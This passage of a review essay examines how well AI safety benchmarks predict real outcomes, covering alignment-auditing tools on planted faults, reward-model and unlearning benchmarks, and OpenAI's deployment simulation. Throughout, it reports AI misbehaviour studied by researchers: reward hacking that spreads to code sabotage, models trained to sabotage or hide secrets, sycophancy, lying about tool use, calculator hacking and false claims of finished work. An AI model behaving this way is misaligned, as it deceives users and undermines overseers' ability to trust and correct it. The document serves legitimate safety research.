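| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people preferred similar plates, the explanation that helped people catch errors, but in the decision task they preferred the other explanation. Accuracy did not reverse. It was tied in the proxy task, which missed a difference that appeared only when the AI gave bad advice. Taking the averages at face value, similar plates would give more correct decisions overall if the AI were wrong more than about one time in six. That threshold is rough because the 3-point difference when the AI was right was not statistically significant.

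Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions could ignore them and follow the advice. The static tests for auditing tools have a similar weakness, because the reader receives all of a tool's output and only has to interpret it. The decision task was still an online exercise with paid workers, so this experiment compares a proxy with a more realistic test, not with real use.

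### Planted faults may be unusually easy to read

Narrow training can leave traces that real faults might not have. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models from which they were made. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

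δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training).

δ often revealed the topic of the training clearly even on random text, which suggests that the training had affected more than the model's handling of that topic. When the researchers added δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered an unrelated request with instructions for baking a cake. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an agent with access to such results did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying details.

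Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so the model learns a constant shift towards that theme, whatever the input. When they removed this shift, the model did worse on its training data and better on unrelated data, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes the model then learned the planted behaviour less well.

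This may be partly why the document-trained models in *AuditBench* were easier to audit. Half of the example conversations were ordinary, while the documents were all about the planted behaviour. Such traces would favour tools that read activations over tools that only question the model. If a real fault developed gradually from varied training data, the activation tools could lose that advantage.

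How much a tool helps depends on training details that a benchmark's builders might consider minor. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In most cases, how well a tool revealed the quirk still depended strongly on how the model had been trained.

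In one method, the researchers changed or added to part of a model's original training data instead of running a separate round of training at the end. This is closer to how a real fault might arise, and it often produced quirks that were harder to read. Quirks were generally much harder to read again in models that had learned them by imitating another model's output. But no training method consistently produced the easiest quirks to read across quirks, tools and base models, so one can't correct a benchmark's scores by subtracting a fixed amount for planted faults. The study doesn't directly show how the tools' ranking changes, because the researchers scored them on different scales.

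Researchers also disagree about how to make model organisms more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends training on pairs of better and worse answers, moving the trained weights partway back towards the original model, and not mixing in ordinary chats. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated text helps, though the advice may be compatible because general text and chats are different kinds of data. The 2026 paper judges realism by criteria that correlate with how easy a model is to audit, but warns that these are themselves proxies, which a developer could satisfy without making the model more realistic.

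Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to test a tool fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen models released with *AuditBench*. Only 7 showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the untrained model. A tool that fails on one of the weaker Qwen models may therefore have had little to find. The main *AuditBench* results, however, use Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model in the *AuditBench* researchers' own tests.

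### Behaviours that nobody planted

Even a full agent run on *AuditBench* measures success against a planted fault. Researchers can't use a real, undiscovered fault instead, because they need to know the answer to score the guesses.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, partly avoid this problem by studying odd behaviour that arises naturally and testing its causes by experiment. Most of their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In one case, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the names were causing the error.

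They then tested whether activation tools help an agent predict the results of such experiments. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. None of the tools made its predictions better than they were when it only read the conversation. The result was the same for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

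All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for active concepts that nobody has mentioned. But a natural error often depends on something visible in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know that this caused the error. The natural-language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

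This is good evidence that success on planted quirks does not guarantee success on natural ones. However, it does not cleanly test the *AuditBench* ranking, because the task changed along with the behaviours. A tool could be bad at predicting the effect of a given edit but still useful for discovering an unknown fault. The test also used only behaviours whose causes the researchers could check by editing the prompt. Auditors would most want these tools for questions they can't check that way, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so.

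Supporters often argue that these tools are most useful for suggesting explanations, which people can then check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved as it did. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to show that the tool adds nothing, but they are a reason to include such guesses as a baseline.

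Some audits have involved models that developers were preparing to release. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into spiritual talk that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit process on planted faults. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Both results suggest that auditing can find important problems, but neither study ranks competing tools on real faults.

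### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers also compare different versions of one tool, and here the differences can be much smaller. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and calculates

z = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vz + c,

where W, V, b and c are learned numbers and σ is a function that sets many of the entries of z to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping only a few entries of z active. Each active entry adds one feature to the reconstruction, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept that people can recognise.

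Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers rely on proxy scores. *SAEBench* (2025) collects many of these and shows that rankings depend on which score is used. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, were much better at separating concepts but slightly worse at reconstructing the activations. Ranking by reconstruction alone would place them too low for tasks that depend on separating concepts.

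Some of the scores are unreliable even as measures of feature quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether switching off the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact, averaged 0.094 at one setting. Two autoencoders would have to differ by almost that much, 0.083, for a single comparison to be reliable. At another setting, this score and Spurious Correlation Removal both fell as training went on, so they would rank an untrained autoencoder above a trained one.

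Chanin also trained four Matryoshka autoencoder designs that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each. On nine of the measures, a different design scored best with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures separated the four designs better than chance, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

The reliable measures agreed moderately on how to rank autoencoders with very different designs (average rank correlation 0.44), but showed almost no agreement on the four similar ones (0.08). The most dependable proxy score was sae-probes, which tests whether a few features are enough to classify text. It uses 113 datasets, while the older version uses 5. At the settings Chanin tested most closely, a difference of 0.008 or less was enough for a reliable comparison, but sae-probes still had trouble separating similar designs.

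Chanin checked some of the scores against a known answer by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. At some settings, Spurious Correlation Removal was negatively correlated with true quality, so it tended to give worse autoencoders higher scores. But recovering artificial features is also a proxy for practical usefulness. A direct test would give the same investigator several autoencoders and compare how many faults it found with each. *AuditBench* gave its agent only one autoencoder, which provided little benefit on any group of models, so its results can't show whether the agent would have found more faults with a higher-scoring one.

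## Do benchmarks pick the training methods that make models safest in use?

The most direct test of a benchmark's ranking of training methods would be to train otherwise identical models with each method, release them to similar groups of users, and see which model caused the least harm. The main published studies of reward models, unlearning and safety training instead compare a benchmark's ranking with results on other benchmarks, or with the output of a model used in place of human judges.

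### What a reward model does

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number r for how good the answer is. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. For two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is about 73%.

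Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training uses the scores to change the language model itself, so that it becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers.

Benchmarks mostly measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of test prompts for which it gives the preferred answer the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,865 prompts, most of which come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts came from people's real conversations with chatbots. The labels came from automatic checks, language models and the researchers rather than from those people. The 450 safety prompts test whether a reward model prefers the right response to potentially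 harmful requests, which is sometimes a refusal.

### Picking answers and training models

The benchmark was a good predictor of how well reward models performed in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers selected with it was 0.87.

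They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning. The benchmark's ranking of these reward models has a Kendall's tau of 0.65 with the best-of-16 results but −0.12 with the results after training (both calculated from the published scores). The benchmark's top reward model also had the best best-of-16 result. Training with it raised the language model's average score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while training with the most effective reward model, which ranked 13th on the benchmark, raised it to 60.7. Choosing by the benchmark would therefore have had a selection regret of 6.2 points in training and none in best-of-16 sampling.

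Much of the difference came from the model each reward model was built on. Some started from Tulu, as did the language model they were used to train, and others started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table compares reward models trained with the same settings on two collections of preference data, Tulu's and Skywork's. Where two runs shared every setting, the table shows the one with the higher benchmark score.

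| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama | Tulu's | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu's | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Skywork's | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The last two columns use different sets of tests, so only scores within the same column are comparable. When two reward models use the same preference data, the one built on Llama always scores higher on the benchmark but gives worse results when used to train a language model. Both model families start from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when the researchers changed how far training could move the language model from its starting point.

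Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model, instead of using that reward model directly. This is sensible, but recipes can also rank differently on the benchmark and in reinforcement learning. Among the reward models built on Tulu, training on Skywork's data gave a higher benchmark score than training on Tulu's data, but worse results when the reward model was used in reinforcement learning. This is probably because the reinforcement learning prompts came from Tulu's collection, so they were unfamiliar to a reward model trained only on Skywork's data.

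The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. Three scored below 45 on it, and the language models trained with them scored between 38.0 and 56.4. But nine reward models with a suitable base and suitable data scored between 50 and 69 on the benchmark, and the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Differences that small could easily be noise, and a wrong choice among these nine would have mattered little.

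Checking a second benchmark would not have revealed the problem. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other sets of scores for the same 17 reward models, and none of them reflected the effect of lineage.

Developers use reward models in ways that are closer to best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning than to a set of ranked answers, but the outcomes here are still benchmark scores. The seven tests in the best-of-16 experiment cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, but none measures safety. The correlation of 0.87 therefore does not show that the reward model with the best score on safety prompts would choose the safest answers.

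### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the language model itself writes. They prove that, whatever the accuracy, the time needed to raise the true quality of the answers by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

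(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

A small example shows how the more accurate of two reward models can be the slower teacher. Suppose a language model gives a good, a fair or a bad answer to a prompt, each a third of the time, and their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model P scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, which is the right order. Reward model Q scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, so it wrongly puts the bad answer above the fair one. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each step multiplies an answer's probability p by

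exp(η × p × (its score − the average score)),

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here η is the step size, which is 3 in this example.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.0003 | 0.127 |
| Average true value, picking the better of two answers | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Average true value after one training step | 0.507 | 0.629 |

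The average starts at 0.5, so Q's training step gains about 19 times as much as P's. P is still better for picking answers, because picking depends only on the order in which the answers are ranked. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. This fits the RewardBench 2 results, where accuracy predicted success at picking answers much better than success in training.

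In this example, multiplying P's scores by 25 would make it the better reward model for training. To rule out differences in units, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model's scores can have low variance if they differ widely only on answers that the language model almost never writes. The same reward model may therefore separate one language model's answers well and another's poorly. This could be one reason lineage matters, although that is a conjecture.

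In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used six reward models to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

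The negative correlation with accuracy is not necessarily typical. The researchers deliberately built one of the six reward models to be perfectly accurate with a low variance, and they note that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models. They also measured "true quality" with another reward model, which stood in for human preferences. The length of training matters too, because an inaccurate reward model can produce faster gains at first. With more training, the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and true quality may fall.

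A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several language models. The reward model that produced the largest improvement varied by language model, so no single ranking of reward models could have been right for all of them. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model but was inaccurate. Its scores rose the most during training, without a matching rise in true quality.

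### Mistakes that matter less

If some of a reward model's mistakes do little harm, a better benchmark might ignore them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mistake can even speed up learning. Suppose the best answer to a question about medicines explains which doses are dangerous, but the model being trained nearly always gives a vague warning instead. If the reward model gives the warning a fairly good score, training makes the warning even more common, and the model may take a very long time to find the better answer. If the reward model wrongly scores the warning as bad, training pushes the model away from it, so the model may find the better answer sooner.

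Shang and colleagues used this idea to revise the accuracy measure. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a worse answer scores at least as high as the preferred one. Their "harm-aware" accuracy does not count the error if every worse answer scores below the language model's current average score on that prompt, because training is unlikely to make such answers more common. Calculating that average requires sample answers from the language model that the developer plans to train.

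The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The revised measure usually predicted the improvement in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it led to lower regret. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative, so a developer using either measure could still pick a poor reward model. The results were similar when a GPT model judged the answers instead of a reward model, so the choice of judge is probably not the main reason the correlations were weak.

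A benchmark might also fail because it assumes that everyone wants the same answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs good-quality answers that differ in whether they meet a particular user's needs. Its ranking of six reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking when used for best-of-16 sampling, and 0.37 when used for reinforcement learning. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

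Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a language model is stronger than these numbers support. A random ordering of six items would have a rank correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals, based on roughly a thousand pairs of answers per subject, show that each reward model's accuracy was measured precisely, but they do not show that the correlation would hold for other reward models. A language model also produced the outcomes by checking answers against each user's listed needs, and no users rated the trained models.

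### Unlearning when topics overlap

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a biological weapon, without damaging the rest. Benchmarks usually test this with a "forget set" of questions that the model should no longer be able to answer and a "retain set" that it should still answer well. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that these benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Its survey of 72 papers on unlearning found that 82% used this design.

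The two sets usually have little in common, so a method can do well by learning to tell them apart. TOFU, a popular benchmark, asks about invented authors, some of whom the model should forget. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that refuses whenever the full name of one of those authors appears in the question or answer. It refused at least 99.7% of the questions about them and answered all the others correctly, although the model had forgotten nothing. It failed only on a question and answer that gave just an author's surname. People who wanted the information would often leave out the full name, so this score is weak evidence of how well the filter would work in practice.

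More elaborate methods can rely on similar clues. ECO, for example, trains a classifier to recognise questions about the unwanted topic, then garbles the model's internal representation of them. On WMDP, a benchmark about dangerous knowledge, the first published version of ECO's classifier perfectly separated these questions from the "retain" questions, which the model should still answer. It relied on a sentence that the test software adds to each question, which contained "college" only for retain questions. Without that sentence, the classifier was right 37% of the time, worse than guessing.

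Thaker and colleagues then asked a forget question and a retain question together. ECO and preference optimisation, which trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten authors, had both scored high on retain questions alone. Their scores fell sharply on the pairs, often because the model refused both questions. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the text it should forget. Its score on retain questions was lower to begin with but barely changed when the questions came in pairs. Which method keeps more of the knowledge users need therefore depends on how often they combine the two kinds of question.

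A change to WMDP's multiple-choice retain questions had an even larger effect. The researchers replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text to be forgotten. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions. A model treated with RMU, the benchmark's own baseline method, lost about 28% in accuracy and was close to guessing. A newer version of RMU, with extra training meant to make it more robust, did worse than guessing in every subject. Both versions' reported retain scores on the unmodified questions were close to the original model's.

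In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to four unlearning benchmarks. They paired questions, put words from the forget set into wrong options, and trained the models a little further on harmless text, such as general college biology for a model that had unlearned dangerous biology. Further training can restore "forgotten" knowledge even when the new text doesn't contain it. Existing methods did much worse on these tests than on the original benchmarks. Simple methods did better on average than more recent ones, and gradient ascent often matched or beat the newer methods.

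These results suggest that the original benchmarks favour newer methods partly because they keep the two kinds of knowledge apart. But the two papers share five authors, so an independent replication would be valuable. The results also compare one proxy with another. Real questions do mix the two kinds of knowledge, as when a patient asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines, since the toxin in Botox is also a potential weapon. But few people would ask about Harry Potter and an unrelated fantasy series in the same message, as one of *BLUR*'s examples does. The new tests show that the original ranking is fragile, but not how often real users would run into the failures.

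### Safety training on chats and on agent tasks

Tests of safety training can have a similar gap if they cover only the kind of situation used in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the coding environments Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not directly rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code when it worked as a programming agent.

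The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. Three other methods worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting ("inoculation prompting"). With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broader misbehaviour.

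The choice of test would have affected which safety training a developer adopted. On chat tests alone, ordinary safety training appears to solve the problem, so there is little reason to use more varied training. Agent tasks show that ordinary training is inadequate. The chat tests mainly fail to separate a partial fix from a better one, which is not quite a rank reversal. Reward-model benchmarks could have the same weakness, since *RewardBench 2* measures safety by a model's replies to prompts and not by what an agent does over a long task.

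This study used real training environments, so it is more realistic than experiments in which researchers plant faults directly. But its outcomes came from evaluations that the researchers designed, so it compares a narrow proxy with a broader one. It shows that chat tests can miss serious misbehaviour, but it does not show which of the three better measures would prevent the most harm among a company's actual users.

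## Do safety tests rank language models as real use does?

When a developer replaces a language model with a newer one, both serve much the same users, so the developer can later check whether its tests ranked the two correctly. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million real conversations. Their study appears to be the most direct published check of a safety ranking against real use, although it ranks finished models rather than methods.

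### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people had with the previous model. Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers pick random user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, delete the rest, and have GPT-5.4 answer instead.

An automated audit searches the new answers for misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add anything important to their list. For each behaviour on the list, they give a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, fixed instructions for flagging new answers that show it. The share of answers it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader grades a sample of GPT-5.4's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

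The forecast for GPT-5.4 is the rate of a given misbehaviour when it answers conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. Each replay covers only one answer, so it leaves out how users would have reacted to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Forecasting whether a behaviour will become more or less common means ranking two models by how often they show it. In real use, GPT-5.2 produced hateful content 17.8 times per 100,000 answers and GPT-5.4 did so 39.0 times. GPT-5.2 also had the lower rate in the replay, at 14.3 compared with 25.1 for GPT-5.4.

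### Which release was safer

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests whose results OpenAI already reports when it releases a model. The tests use prompts from real users that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and they cover nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, extremism and self-harm. Nine kinds of content and three changes of model give 27 pairs of rates to put in order. The taus below are calculated from the published forecasts, and a predicted tie counts as neither right nor wrong.

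| Change in the real rate | Pairs | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right | Tau, replay | Tau, Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Replay was clearly better when the real rate changed a lot. It also did well on the behaviours that Challenging Prompts does not cover, such as lying about tools. Across all 20 behaviours, it got the direction of the change right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

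For smaller changes, replay did little better than chance. Some of these changes were too small to give a meaningful order. Self-harm content, for example, went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Leaving such pairs out is reasonable when judging the method, but a developer learns which rates changed a lot only after the release. Before then, the figures for all 27 pairs are the better guide to how far the developer can trust a forecast.

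Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three pairs, replay was right on 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts on 7 of 10. The rate of extremist content in real use changed between 2.5-fold and 18-fold from one model to the next, so the test did miss real differences. But these rates are so low that, with about 200,000 conversations per model, the fall from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would be based on about six cases in total.

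Challenging Prompts did worse even though both methods use real prompts, which suggests that selecting prompts for difficulty can distort a ranking. For example, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing in real use fell from 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 19.7 with GPT-5.1. Replay also showed a fall, from 26.1 to 14.3. But on the challenging prompts, which were known to cause trouble, unsafe answers rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

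Williams and colleagues did not test how well handwritten or synthetic prompts would have predicted the same changes. They treat Challenging Prompts as a strong example of existing tests, but synthetic prompts might do better or worse.

OpenAI still uses fixed tests for purposes that include comparing generations of models and catching regressions, according to RBC-Ukraine's report on a later OpenAI article about safety evaluation. According to the same report, OpenAI also has AI agents search for weaknesses that fixed tests miss, but the agents' results do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. One model could therefore have more weaknesses that the agents can find than another, yet misbehave less often with ordinary users.

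### Forecasting the rates themselves

In a preregistered test, Williams and colleagues checked whether replay would forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour rates better than simply reusing GPT-5.2's. They scored each forecast by how likely it made the observed counts. Replay did not do better overall (p = 0.66). It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9.

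A forecast of no change can be accurate on average simply because most rates stay about the same. But it treats the two models as equally safe, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

The table shows some of replay's best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
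| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The model lied about its tools about three times as often as its predecessor, and replay forecast this almost exactly. Replay's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. It was so far below GPT-5.2's real rate that a developer would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common.

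Such an error could occur because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the system that regenerates the answers differs from the one that serves users. The researchers separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. The gap between r(5.4 → 5.4) and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the difference between the systems, because the model and the conversations are the same. The gap between r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) comes from the difference between the conversations.

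Most of the large errors came from the system. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since corrected a mismatch that probably caused much of the problem, but measuring how much this helps would require a new set of forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is weak evidence about which model is safer, because it mostly reflects differences between behaviours. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, so even crude forecasts would correlate highly with the real rates.

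Real use does not always give a stable ranking either. Rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week while the same model was in service. The median size of this variation was larger than the median change between successive models, although the largest changes were between models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. When two models have similar rates, their order may therefore depend on which weeks are measured.

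### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI built the models, supplied the traffic and trained the grader, and no outsider can repeat the study on the same private conversations. Using the same grader for the replay and real use makes the two rates comparable, but it can also hide the grader's errors. If the grader missed most of a model's subtle deception in both settings, the forecast would look accurate even though both rates were too low. If it missed more deception in one model than in another, the simulated and real rankings could be wrong in the same way.

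The researchers finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results, although they had revised the forecasts after the model's release. They analysed the earlier releases in retrospect. After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured replay. The p-value for replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts in forecasting rates rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer treat that result as confirmatory.

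If one model fails in a particular way once in ten million conversations and another never does, replaying one million conversations would probably miss the difference. Deliberate attempts to provoke the failure are more likely to reveal that difference.

A ranking also covers only the behaviours that someone measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's account the following month, the update had generally looked good in its standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Wider use convinced OpenAI that the old version was better, although the tests and the trial had favoured the new one. This is close to a true rank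 reversal, but the final order rests on OpenAI's judgment, not on a measured rate of harm.

### Older public conversations

Outside researchers can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting rates correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time on average, which is better than chance and would correspond to a tau of about 0.28 if there were no ties.

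Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models by adding o3 and GPT-5. For each of 18 behaviours, they ranked the models by how often each one misbehaved in WildChat and again by how often it did so in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57. This is Spearman's correlation, which for n models is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)).

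If a test ranks five models correctly except for swapping the best and the third best, its rank correlation with real use is 0.6, so a correlation at this level can still lead to choosing the wrong model. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the correlation was positive on average across many behaviours. It is also somewhat surprising, because the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

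WildChat prompts also exposed a fault that did not exist when people wrote them. Calculator hacking began with GPT-5.1, which did it at similar rates on WildChat prompts and in real use. The old conversations evidently contained enough questions that trigger it.

WildChat did much worse on behaviours in agentic work, where a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six behaviours in this group, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors in the forecast rates for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this, because the average error across all the misaligned behaviours, most of which are in this group, was only 3.6-fold. WildChat probably did worse here because it consists mostly of short chats, with little of the tool use that produces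 these faults.

These errors in rates do not necessarily change how the models rank, and the researchers do not report a separate rank correlation for the agentic behaviours. But models differ in how they use tools, so a company choosing an agent has little reason to assume that WildChat would rank the candidates correctly.

### WildChat and Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They collected each model's answers to 10,000 prompts, then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to classify whether each answer contained misaligned behaviour. They gave it no list of behaviours to look for, because companies disagree about what their models should refuse.

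They compared the resulting order with published scores from Petri, the automated tester that *AuditBench* also tried as an auditing tool. Petri generates its own multi-turn conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to human oversight. Eleven models had scores from both methods, and WildChat and Petri ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, a tau of 0.93.

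The two methods have little in common. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but do not know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversation may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat measures a broad kind of safety. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, even though its scenarios are designed to find rarer and more serious ones. Both methods would then measure everyday quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

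Ranking the models only on Petri's most serious scenarios would help show which explanation is right. If the WildChat ranking still matched, the first explanation would become more plausible.

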